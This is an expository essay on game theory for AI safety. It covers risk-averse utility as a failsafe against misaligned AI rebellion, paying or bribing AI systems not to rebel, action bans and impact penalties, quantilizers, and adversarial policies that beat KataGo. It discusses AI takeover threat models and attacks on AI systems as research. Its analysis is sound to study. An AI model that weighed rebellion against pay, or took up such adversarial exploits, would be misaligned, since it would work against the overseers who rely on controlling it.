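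The contest between the square-root player and the resource-maximizing rival is one of these. Multiply the player's utilities by 8.5, which turns 10 and 6 into 85 and 51, and add 15 whenever the rival plays left. For the rival, count the units it concedes as losses, and add a further loss of 15 whenever the player uses the second action. The player's gains and the rival's losses are now the same table:

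| | Rival plays left | Rival plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 100 | 0 |
| **Second action** | 15 | 51 |

In the equilibrium of this zero-sum game, the player uses the first action with probability 9/34 and the rival plays left with probability 3/8. The original contest has the same equilibrium because the changes did not alter any best responses.

In the original contest, however, the player's security strategy was to use the first action with probability 3/8. The bonus doesn't change the player's best response to any given move, but it changes which move hurts the player most. Strategically equivalent games therefore have the same equilibrium, but the security strategy can differ from the equilibrium strategy. If the rival plays its part of the equilibrium, both strategies give the player an expected utility of 3.75, but only the 3/8 mixture guarantees it.

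When two players have two actions each, any game in which their best responses form a cycle can be rewritten this way as a zero-sum game, but larger games usually can't. When a game can be rewritten, the players can find an equilibrium with the linear programs that solve zero-sum games. Khan and colleagues note that the idea has been central to recent work on computing equilibria.

### The case for risk-averse AI

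So far risk aversion has looked like a handicap for whoever employs the agent. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's report, want it in AI systems anyway, as a failsafe against misalignment. They recommend a particular utility function over an AI's own wealth w:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. α sets how cautious the agent is, and the report mostly uses α = 0.01 with wealth in dollars. Utility never exceeds 1, however large the prize. The agent's choices also don't depend on how rich it is.

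Suppose that a misaligned AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability 50%, bringing it enormous wealth, and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Its developers offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

and an offer of $394 is enough. Spread out as a wage, with the AI discounting future money at 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half of the universe's resources, even if it trusted the promise completely.

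This works because the offer introduces a third outcome. If the AI had to fight and could only win everything or lose everything, risk aversion would change nothing about how it fought. The proposal depends on the relationship between the AI and its developers *not* being zero-sum, and a risk-averse AI finds much more to gain from a peaceful outcome. (Whether such bargains would hold is a matter for the later section on conflict between humans, AI systems and states.)

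The degree of risk aversion, α, matters, but a wide range of values would work. An AI with too high an α would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If α were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000 but would still accept about $3.94 million rather than rebel.

The proposal includes a remedy for the principal who lost 4 units, which is to adjust the agent's payments. Thornley and MacAskill observe that most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own money, and that their employers design bonuses that make them take more risk with the fund's. In the contest over 100 units, the principal can likewise pay the square-root agent $100 if it wins 100 units, $12.96 if it wins 36, and nothing otherwise. The square roots of these payments are 10, 3.6 and 0, which are proportional to the units. The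 agent then uses the first action with probability 9/34, as its principal would want. This requires the principal to know the agent's utility function fairly well and to observe how many units it won.

The limits are clearest for very powerful systems. An AI that is certain to receive $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. Some future systems might be that confident. The report acknowledges this, and its proposal relies on the weaker systems that come first, which could be paid to reveal their misalignment or do safety research.

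### Who else could buy a risk-averse AI

An agent that works for 10 cents a day might work for someone else for 11. This objection is most serious when an adversary looks likely to win, such as another AI system on its way to taking control. The adversary could make believable promises and threats to a risk-averse AI.

Forethought replies that risk-averse agents care more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. If the AI thinks it has a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developers and at most a 50% chance of being paid by an outsider, it will turn the outsider down even if the outsider offers the whole universe. Developers can also build a record of paying, while an outsider's offer might be one of the developers' own tests.

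This works well against a rich bidder whom the AI doesn't trust, but it helps the outsider if the AI trusts the outsider more than the developers. Suppose the AI thinks the outsider has a 60% chance of paying and the developers have a 51% chance. The outsider can then win with an offer of $190, and the developers cannot win the AI back with any offer, because 51% of the maximum utility is only 0.51. They would have to become more trustworthy, which is hard for a side that seems to be losing.

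Threats are a bigger problem than bribes. CARA utility is bounded above but not below, and losses weigh heavily. An AI with $500 saved would rather keep it than accept a 99% chance of unlimited wealth with a 1% chance of ending up with nothing. An adversary who could credibly threaten those savings would not need to offer much. So the objection still holds when the other side is visibly stronger, which is the situation that matters most for conflict. The reply seems right before that point, when developers control the AI's surroundings and outsiders have no record of paying.

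### Does trained risk aversion carry over to high stakes?

Ordinary training may already make models somewhat risk-averse. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models on economic decisions and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest systematically increased risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8%, and prompting did not remove the effect. A company that puts such a model in charge of a contest over resources may therefore unintentionally have an agent that is more cautious than the company itself.

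The failsafe requires more, because developers can only afford to train on small gambles, and a real chance to seize power is an enormous one. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion generalizes from small stakes to very large ones in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it on low-stakes choices, then offered it a choice between a safe "Cooperate" option and a gamble for resources up to 98 orders of magnitude beyond the training stakes.

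| Training method | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of risk-averse answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions where options tie | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | 39% |

The effect also appeared in larger and smaller models and in other model families. That is a lot of transfer for such simple methods, but the best of the trained models still gambled about three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this is not consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. An AI that gambled at that rate and had ten independent opportunities to rebel would pass up all ten less than 3% of the time.

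A model might also have learned surface features of the questions rather than an attitude to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training models to adopt a character. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as though they were always given the description. The training situations were open-ended and excluded menus of options with numerical probabilities, the format used in the test.

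In one test question, an agent with $70,000 must choose between two options. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The correct choice for a CARA agent with α = 0.01 is the first, although the second is worth about $665,000 more on average. At these stakes, the agent is in effect minimizing its chance of a loss.

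The character-trained models did about as well on such questions as models trained directly on the format. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for instance by placing the decision within a longer piece of work or having the model act through a software tool, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time. The models trained on the original format did so 46 to 57% of the time. With the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

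In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time, but only weakly to lives saved or to a user's money. The weak transfer to a user's money may be welcome, because the proposal is for an AI to be cautious with its own resources. An AI that was equally cautious with its principal's resources would bring back the loss of 4 units.

Some of the training produced too much risk aversion. The larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right *degree* of risk aversion. This error makes a sure theft of $10 attractive. The experiments measured how models choose between gambles. None included an opponent, so they don't show how the same models would play a contest like the one over 100 units.

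As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer short-term rewards. This could make deals more expensive, because Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment for work that is hard to judge. If the AI must wait five years, the $394 offer has to grow to about $633 at a discount rate of 10% a year, or about $1,460 at 30%.

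## What limits on permitted actions cost

A risk-averse agent values outcomes differently from its principal, but it can still take any action. Developers can also make an AI system careful by limiting what it does, either by forbidding some actions or by penalizing them. In a zero-sum game, no such limit can raise the payoff the system can guarantee, and the reduction ranges from nothing to most of what was at stake.

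### Forbidding an action

For a mixed strategy p, let g(p) be the payoff that p guarantees, meaning the minimum of u(p, q) over everything the opponent can do. This number does not depend on which other strategies the player could have chosen. A ban leaves the player with only those mixtures that give the forbidden actions probability zero. Each of them was available before the ban and guarantees as much as it did then, so

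max of g(p) over permitted p ≤ max of g(p) over all p = v,

where v is the value of the full game. The two sides are equal exactly when some permitted mixture guarantees v. A ban is therefore free if at least one security strategy of the full game never uses the forbidden actions, and otherwise it costs something. The restricted game is still zero-sum, so the player's equilibrium payoff cannot rise either. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, set a version of this result as an exercise.

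In the two-server game, the defender's only security strategy protects A three times in four and B the rest of the time, so banning either action lowers the value of the game. A ban on protecting B lowers it from −3/4 to −1, and a ban on protecting A lowers it to −3. *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012) shows that this situation is fairly general. If both players have the same number of actions, the payoff table meets a mild technical condition, and each player has an optimal strategy that uses every action, then those strategies are the only optimal ones, and banning any of the defender's actions lowers the value.

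The defender pays for either ban only if the attacker notices it and stops playing its old mixture.

When a game has spare actions, it is easy to find one that can be banned without hurting the defender. Suppose the defender can also watch both servers lightly, which limits the loss to 1 whichever server the attacker hits. Protecting A is always at least as good, so a ban on watching does no harm against the attacks in the table. But suppose the attacker learns to steal passwords, and the defender then loses 2 under either kind of protection but only 1 by watching. The ban would now lower the payoff the defender can guarantee from −1 to −2.

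Bans that are harmless individually can also hurt a player when combined. In von Stengel's example with many equilibria, the column player can hold the row player's payoff to 1 by always choosing the left column or by tossing a coin between the other two. Banning only the left column or only the middle one leaves one of these strategies available, so the column player can still hold the row player to 1. Banning both leaves only the right column, and the row player gets 2. A developer who tests safety rules one at a time could miss this.

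### Charging for an action

Now suppose the defender may protect A but incurs a penalty c each time it does. The penalty counts only in the defender's objective and neither damages the servers nor benefits the attacker.

One might expect the defender to protect A less often. But the defender's equilibrium mixture has to keep the *attacker* indifferent between its targets, and the attacker's payoffs have not changed, so the defender still protects A with probability 3/4. The attacker is the one who adjusts. If it hits A with probability q, protecting A costs the defender c + (1 − q) on average and protecting B costs 3q. These are equal when

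q = (1 + c)/4.

| Penalty for protecting A | Attacker hits A | Defender protects A | Real expected loss | Loss including penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | always | never | 3 | 3 |

As the penalty c rises, the attacker hits A more often, which gives the defender just enough reason to keep protecting it. At c = 3 the attacker hits A every time and cannot increase this incentive further. Protecting A never saves the defender more than 3, so when c is above 3, protecting B is better whatever the attacker does. The defender then leaves A unprotected and loses 3. At exactly c = 3 the defender is indifferent, and the game has equilibria with real losses anywhere between 3/4 and 3.

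The defender doesn't need to trust the attacker to play an equilibrium. The penalty is the same whichever server the attacker hits, so it doesn't change which attack hurts most, and the 3/4 mixture is still the defender's security strategy for any penalty below 3. (The game with the penalty is strategically zero-sum, since adding c to the attacker's payoff whenever the defender protects A makes the payoffs cancel.)

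Whether abandoning A is a mistake depends on what the penalty measures. If protecting A means cutting off a hospital's network, and this does harm worth 4, the defender is right to give A up. If the penalty is only a crude precaution and protecting A is harmless, the defender has lost 9/4 without preventing any harm.

### Why larger games behave differently

The defender's mixture stays the same only because both players mix over all their actions. Herold and Kuzmics (2024) show in *Farkas' Lemma and Complete Indifference* when that is possible: an opponent can make a player indifferent between all its actions exactly when no mixture of the player's own actions beats another against everything the opponent can do. In the two-server game, a penalty above 3 breaks this condition because protecting B then beats protecting A against both attacks.

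With more actions, the condition can fail at a much lower penalty. Suppose the defender can again watch both servers for a loss of 1. With a penalty of c for protecting A, the 3/4 mixture gives the defender a loss of 3/4 × (1 + c) whichever server the attacker hits. This exceeds 1 when c is above 1/3, so the defender gives up protecting A and switches to watching. Watching raises its real loss from 3/4 to 1, but keeps it well below 3.

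There is a general limit on the damage. Let C(p) be the expected penalty for using the mixture p. An agent that counts the penalty as a cost chooses the mixture p′ that maximizes g(p) − C(p). If p\* is a security strategy of the original game, p′ must do at least as well by this measure, so

g(p′) ≥ v − (C(p\*) − C(p′)).

The real guarantee therefore falls by no more than the penalties the agent avoids. In the two-server game with c just above 3, the defender avoids about 3/4 × 3 = 9/4 in penalties by abandoning A, and its guarantee falls by exactly 9/4. A small penalty can never lower the guarantee by much in a zero-sum game, even a large one where it changes the agent's strategy. A ban works like an unlimited penalty, so the loss it can cause has no such limit.

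### Impact penalties

Real proposals for impact penalties do not charge a fixed price per action. One of the best known is attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced. An AUP agent pays for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) writes the agent's reward for taking action a in situation s as

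R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

To compute the penalty, the designer picks some auxiliary goals and a baseline action, such as doing nothing. For each goal, the agent compares how well it could do after action a with how well it could do after the baseline action. The penalty adds up the sizes of these differences, so gains in ability count as much as losses. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and SCALE puts it in comparable units.

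The auxiliary goals don't have to be well chosen. In the 2019 experiments on small grid worlds, agents avoided side effects even when the goals were random. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid side effects in larger simulated environments, though performance dropped modestly.

An opponent makes the choice of baseline much more important. Suppose that leaving the protection on B counts as doing nothing, that the only auxiliary goal is to keep the servers running, with A worth 3 and B worth 1, and that the scale is 1. If the attacker is certain to hit A, moving the protection there saves 3. It also improves the auxiliary goal by 3 compared with doing nothing, so the penalty is 3λ. If λ is above 1, the penalty exceeds the gain and the agent lets the attacker take A. In a conflict, doing nothing often means losing,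 so an agent that measures its impact against doing nothing will count a successful defence as a large impact. A designer could avoid this by making the normal defensive routine the baseline, but the agent would then be penalized for departing from the routine when the attacker finds a way around it.

Penalties also have drawbacks that the payoff table doesn't show. The blog post *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* lists extra computation, implementation time and training time, and warns that competition encourages people to cut corners on safety measures that add such overhead. So even a penalty that leaves the agent's strategy unchanged could put its developer at a disadvantage.

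### Agents that optimize less

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two designs that limit how hard an agent optimizes. A satisficer takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold, and a quantilizer picks at random from the top few per cent of actions. The hope is that an agent has to search harder to find a way to cheat its objective than to find the behaviour its designers wanted.

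A satisficer is a poor fit for the two-server game because it doesn't randomize. If it settles on protecting A, a choice that never loses more than 1, an attacker who notices will hit B every time. A quantilizer does randomize, though for a different reason.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximizer that is told to make money on the stock market and does so even if that causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines quantilizers formally. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, usually the actions of human demonstrators. It ranks these actions by its stated objective and samples from the top fraction q. If q = 0.1, it imitates the best tenth of what the humans do, and if q = 1, it simply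 imitates them.

A quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the human demonstrators do. If a harm that the objective leaves out averages at most k when the demonstrators act, it averages at most k/q when the quantilizer acts. Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee when the objective may overstate how good an action is but never understates it. Quantilizing is therefore a form of worst-case play that guards against errors in the agent's objective rather than against a rival.

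A rival faces an agent with a cap on each action's probability. By the same argument as for bans, the cap is harmless only if some security strategy fits under it, which requires

q ≤ D(a)/p\*(a)

for every action a that the security strategy p\* uses. If the demonstrators protect each server half the time, q can be at most (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

Even when the cap allows the security strategy, the quantilizer may not play it, because it doesn't look for one. If it ranks protecting A first, it matches the security strategy only when q is exactly 2/3, where it protects A with probability 3/4 and its expected loss against a maximizer is 3/4. At q = 1 it protects A or B with equal probability and its expected loss is 1.5, and at q = 1/2 it always protects A and loses 1. The match at 2/3 is a coincidence of these payoffs. If the agent expected attacks mostly on B and ranked protecting B first, q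 = 2/3 would leave A unprotected three days in four, for an expected loss of 2.25.

The base distribution matters more as the conflict becomes less familiar. If the demonstrators protected A only one time in ten, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 would protect it at most one time in five and lose at least 2.4 against a maximizer. The quantilizer can never take an action that no demonstrator took, even if it is the only answer to a new attack. Reducing q raises the cap on actions the demonstrators did take, but weakens the protection against hidden harms by the same factor.

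Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a flawed objective. The quantilizers did better by the true measure than agents that maximized the flawed objective, but plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers on two of the three tasks. None of the tasks had an opponent looking for gaps in the demonstrations.

### Deferring to a user's mistakes

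An AI that defers to its user won't use strategies the user rejects, so its actions are limited even where no written rule restricts them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) considers the assumption that humans with aligned AI can gain about as much influence over the future as an unaligned AI of similar size, by using analogous strategies. In the comments, Wei Dai objects that users make all kinds of mistakes, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands what the user ultimately wants and pursues it directly, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit the mistakes.

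In the two-server game, the harm from a restriction depends on the opponent. Suppose a user wrongly insists on protecting B every day, and the AI complies. This doesn't change the expected loss if the only threat is random faults that hit A one time in four, but it raises the expected loss by 9/4 against an attacker who adapts.

Christiano replies that the preferences he has in mind are less specific than an instruction to start a car company, and closer to "make me money, and leave me in control of the company". A user with these preferences has no reason to veto protecting A. Dai answers that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower preferences, and suspects him of using narrow preferences to argue that the AI is safe and broad ones to argue that it can compete. Christiano says that the narrow designs were components for use in training, and that the AI people deploy would learn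 from an even smarter AI that knows as much as its unaligned rivals do about which resources are useful.

Dai is right that deference can be a disadvantage in a conflict, but how much of one depends on what the user vetoes. A user who only insists on staying in control may rule out nothing that a security strategy needs, but one who vetoes every plan they can't understand will probably rule out a great deal, because one of the mistakes Dai worries about is failing to understand a subtle strategy. The disagreement is about whether people, with help from AI systems they trust, can judge plans they could not have made.

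### When losing an option helps

Outside zero-sum games, a ban can make a player better off. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a small example, with the row player's payoff listed first:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Action a is dominant for the row player, since it gives 1 more than b whatever the column player does. The column player expects a and chooses c, so each player gets 1. If a rule forbids a, the column player expects b and chooses d, so the row player gets 2 and the column player still gets 1. The ban helps the row player because it changes the column player's best response from c to d, which is better for the row player. In a zero-sum game, the column player could switch to a response that is better for the row player only by lowering its own payoff.

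However, the row player's *guarantee* has fallen from 1 to 0, because b yields 0 if the column player chooses c. The proof about bans applies to guarantees in every game, but it applies to equilibrium payoffs only in zero-sum games. The column player also has to know about the ban, since the row player gets 0 if the column player is unaware of it and chooses c. Even a known ban is less effective here than a credible promise to play a just under half the time. The column player would still choose d, and the row player would get almost 2.5.

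The gain can be much larger, as in the Traveler's Dilemma, which Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) analyse in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*. In the usual version, an airline has lost two travellers' identical bags, and each traveller claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. The airline pays both travellers the lower claim, but if the claims differ, it adds 2 for the traveller who claimed less and subtracts 2 for the other. Each traveller wants to claim one dollar less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Now suppose one traveller can claim only 100, and the other knows this. The other does best by claiming 99 and gets 101, while the restricted traveller gets 97 instead of 2. Her guarantee has again fallen, from 2 to 0, since the other traveller could still claim 2.

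Other restrictions can leave a player worse off. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) studies a leader who can commit only to certain sets of actions, and shows that she may end up with less than in her worst equilibrium without commitment. This cannot happen if she can also choose not to commit. In games with some common interest, a limit on an AI's actions may therefore help or hurt it, depending on which actions the limit rules out and whether the other side can see the limit.

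## Imperfect players on either side

A security strategy may fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes, and a player's own mistakes can leave them with a much weaker guarantee than they think they have.

### An attacker who picks servers at random

Suppose the attacker in the two-server game tosses a fair coin each day to choose its target. This attacker hits A too often, but the defender's security strategy gains nothing from the mistake and still loses 3/4 on average. A defender who always protects A loses 1 when the attacker hits B and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of 1/2.

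The defender can also move only part of the way. If it protects A with probability p = 3/4 + d, its average loss to the coin-tosser is

1/2 × p + 1/2 × 3(1 − p) = 3/2 − p = 3/4 − d.

A maximizer would respond by hitting B, and the defender would lose p, or 3/4 + d. Each step towards exploiting the coin-tosser therefore adds exactly as much to the loss against a maximizer as it saves against the coin-tosser. In a single encounter, a defender that wants to minimize its average loss should make the switch only if it thinks it is more likely to be facing the coin-tosser than the maximizer.

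Other mistakes change the ratio of gain to risk. Against an attacker who always hits A, the same step gains 3d and still risks only d. Against one who always hits B, the defender has to protect B more often, which gains d and risks 3d.

The usual measure of this risk is exploitability, which is how far a strategy's guarantee falls below the value of the game. With v for the value and u(p, q) for the player's expected payoff, as before,

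ex(p) = v − min over q of u(p, q).

A security strategy has an exploitability of 0, the lowest possible. Always protecting A has an exploitability of 1/4, since it guarantees −1 in a game whose value is −3/4. Tossing a coin to choose which server to protect has an exploitability of 3/4, and always protecting B has one of 9/4.

### Exploiting an opponent safely

A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. A player with a model of its opponent can pick ε and then choose the ε-safe strategy that does best against the model. With ε = 0.1, the defender protects A with probability 0.85. Its average loss is 0.65 against the coin-tosser and at most 0.85 against any other attacker.

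*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a fixed limit of this kind to repeated games with hidden information. The limit covers every strategy the agent uses, including those it tries only to learn about the opponent. But the limit resets each round, so a maximizer who faced the defender for 100 days could take an extra 10 in total.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives a method for exploiting an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), an earlier paper had conjectured that no such method existed. The player keeps a budget that starts at zero, so it begins with a security strategy. After each round, it calculates the expected payoff of its mixed strategy against the action the opponent actually took, and adds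 any excess over the value of the game to the budget. In the next round, it may use any strategy whose exploitability is no greater than the budget, and it picks the one that does best against its model of the opponent. If the model is wrong and the round goes badly, it subtracts the shortfall from the budget.

This is safe. A strategy can never fall further below the value than its exploitability, so the budget never drops below zero. Because the budget is also the running total of the player's gains and losses relative to the value, the player's expected total is never lower than the total a security strategy guarantees.

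The player must not count luck as winnings. A defender who happens to protect the right server loses nothing that day, but its mixture still had an expected loss of 3/4. If it treated the difference as winnings, it would play risky strategies after lucky days and safe ones after unlucky days. Against a maximizer, the risky strategies would lose more than 3/4 on average and the safe ones exactly 3/4, so overall it would lose more than 3/4 a day on average.

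Only gifts add to the budget. A gift is an action that does worse than the attacker's best response against the defender's security strategy. The two-server game has no gifts because both attacks are worth exactly 3/4 against the security strategy, so the budget stays at zero and the defender can never exploit the coin-tosser without some risk. If the attacker could also hit an empty decoy server, which would do the defender no harm, a single hit on it would add 3/4 to the budget. That is enough to protect A on each of the next three days whatever the attacker does. An attacker could hit the decoy on purpose to lure the defender into a predictable routine, but it would take a loss first and could never win back more than it had lost.

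A player can use a very small stake in place of gifts. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a player can exploit weak opponents in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk". A simple betting rule for the two-server game illustrates this. The defender starts with a budget of 0.01 and each day sets d, the extra probability of protecting A, to a third of its budget. A hit on A then doubles the budget and a hit on B reduces it by a third, so one of each multiplies it by 4/3. Against the coin-tosser, the budget typically reaches 3/4 in about a month, at which point d is 1/4 and the defender protects A every day. If the attacker is instead a maximizer, the defender loses at most 0.01 more over the whole contest than it would have with its security strategy.

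So a cautious player in a long contest doesn't have to ignore its opponent's mistakes. But it needs to see what the opponent did each time, and it needs many rounds to build up a budget, so this approach doesn't help in a single decisive encounter.

### Restricted Nash responses

Searching through all the ε-safe strategies is impractical in a large game. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) note in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* that researchers had done this only for rock-paper-scissors. They propose a shortcut called a restricted Nash response.

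The player first builds a model of the opponent from past games. It then imagines an opponent who must follow the model with probability w and may otherwise play however it likes. In poker, this means adding a hidden coin toss at the start of each hand that decides whether the opponent has to follow the model. The player solves the resulting zero-sum game with the usual methods, and its side of the solution is the restricted Nash response. At w = 0 this is a security strategy, and at w = 1 it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that for any w above 0 it is the best response to the model among all ε-safe strategies for some ε, where ε limits how exploitable a strategy can be.

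In the two-server game with the coin-tosser as the model, the defender's response changes abruptly at w = 1/2. Below that, the free part of the attacker's play can hit B often enough to bring the overall share of attacks on A down to 1/4, and the defender keeps its 3/4 mixture. Above it, the attacker can no longer do this, and the defender protects A every time. There is no intermediate response because gains and risks trade one for one.

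Johanson and colleagues studied two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have a fixed size. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750. They first computed approximate best responses to seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands of each program's play. Every response beat the program it was designed for, but most lost badly to the others. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 per hand from it and lost between 305 and 701 to each of the seven other programs in the tournament. Even when two programs differed only in how long they had run the same solving method, the response to one won 30% less from the other than the response designed for that program did.

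An approximate equilibrium strategy didn't lose to any of the seven programs, but it won only 93 per hand from A60. Restricted Nash responses were a much better compromise. A player could greatly reduce its exploitability by giving up a small part of its winnings against the model.

These responses are safe only if the calculation behind them is accurate, and Johanson and colleagues computed theirs in a simplified version of poker. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) removes this weakness in games small enough to solve. Its agent proposes an exploiting strategy from the frequencies it has observed. Before using the strategy, it finds the worst case by computing an exact best response in the original game.

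### Why a winning record proves little

A player's own errors are harder to detect than its opponent's, and winning doesn't reveal them. The minimum in the formula for exploitability runs over every possible opponent. A test against one opponent, q′, shows only that

ex(p) ≥ v − u(p, q′).

If the strategy earns more than the value of the game against q′, the right side is negative and the test shows nothing, because exploitability is never below zero. Tests against particular opponents can therefore prove that exploitability is high if the strategy loses, but no number of wins can prove that it is low.

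For example, a defender who always protects A might face a hundred attackers who each hit A at least half the time. The defender loses no more than 1/2 on average to any of them, which is better than the value of the game. If the next attacker always hits B, the defender loses 1 every time. In a larger game the contrast can be much greater. A program might blunder in only one position in a billion, and ordinary opponents might almost never reach it. The program's record will look perfect until it meets an opponent who knows about the position and can steer every game towards it.

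The least exploitable program does not necessarily win the most. Trevor Davis (2015) points to extensive evidence that exploitability can correlate poorly with results in one-on-one play, because it ignores how likely the worst case is. Someone who wants to win a tournament against known entrants should measure something else. But exploitability is the right measure if the opponent can study the program for as long as it likes before attacking.

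### Poker, where the guarantee could be checked

For years, researchers built poker programs in three steps (Johanson, 2016). They shrank the game to a manageable size, solved the small version and translated its decisions back into the real game. In the 2007 experiments, the small version had about 6.45 billion states and the real game had nearly a billion billion. A security strategy for the small version guarantees its value only against opponents who ignore the distinctions that version omits, but real opponents can use them.

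In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues reported that they had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em without shrinking the game in this way. Their program played both sides. At every decision, it added up how much better each alternative would have done, called that alternative's regret, and shifted its play towards the alternatives with the most regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, if the average regret on each side is at most ε, then the average strategies over the whole run have an exploitability of at most 2ε. Poker with more than two players offers no such guarantee. The computation took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores.

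The final strategy had an exploitability of about 0.986 on the scale where always folding loses 750. Bowling and colleagues calculated this figure by computing a best response over the entire game, so it doesn't depend on which opponents were available for testing. Someone who played that best response for twelve hours a day for seventy years could not be statistically confident of having come out ahead.

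### Go, where it could not

Go has around 10^172 possible states, too many to compute an exact best response. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves. Researchers have proved that idealized versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which raises the hope that a program far stronger than any human has come close to one.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random settings. It could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internals. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

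The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. But a new adversary, trained against the repaired version, exploited a different weakness by letting KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo failed to defend. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the ring was captured, often until one move before.

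This cyclic attack beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for it to play well above human level. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million. A perfect player taking each colour equally often would win at least half its games against anyone, so KataGo's win rate of under 3% at the lower setting puts its exploitability there at 47 percentage points or more, out of a possible 50.

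The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. This bears on the worry about careful and reckless AI systems because KataGo was much the stronger player in general but still lost to an opponent trained only to beat it.

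### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied this defence and two others. The second was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The table gives the results of new attacks on the first two defences.

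| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examines per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |

Even 512 positions per move is well above the 64 or so at which KataGo becomes superhuman. The attack with the elongated ring took less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program. In the arms race, each new version of KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against, as long as it searched enough. People recognize the various rings as the same trick and easily defend against them all, but training KataGo against one ring did not reliably help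 it against the next.

The third defence was a different kind of neural network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which process the board in small patches. Tseng and colleagues instead built a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which relates every part of the board to every other part, but cyclic attacks beat it too. The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because training only against an opponent that plays the same way gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge.

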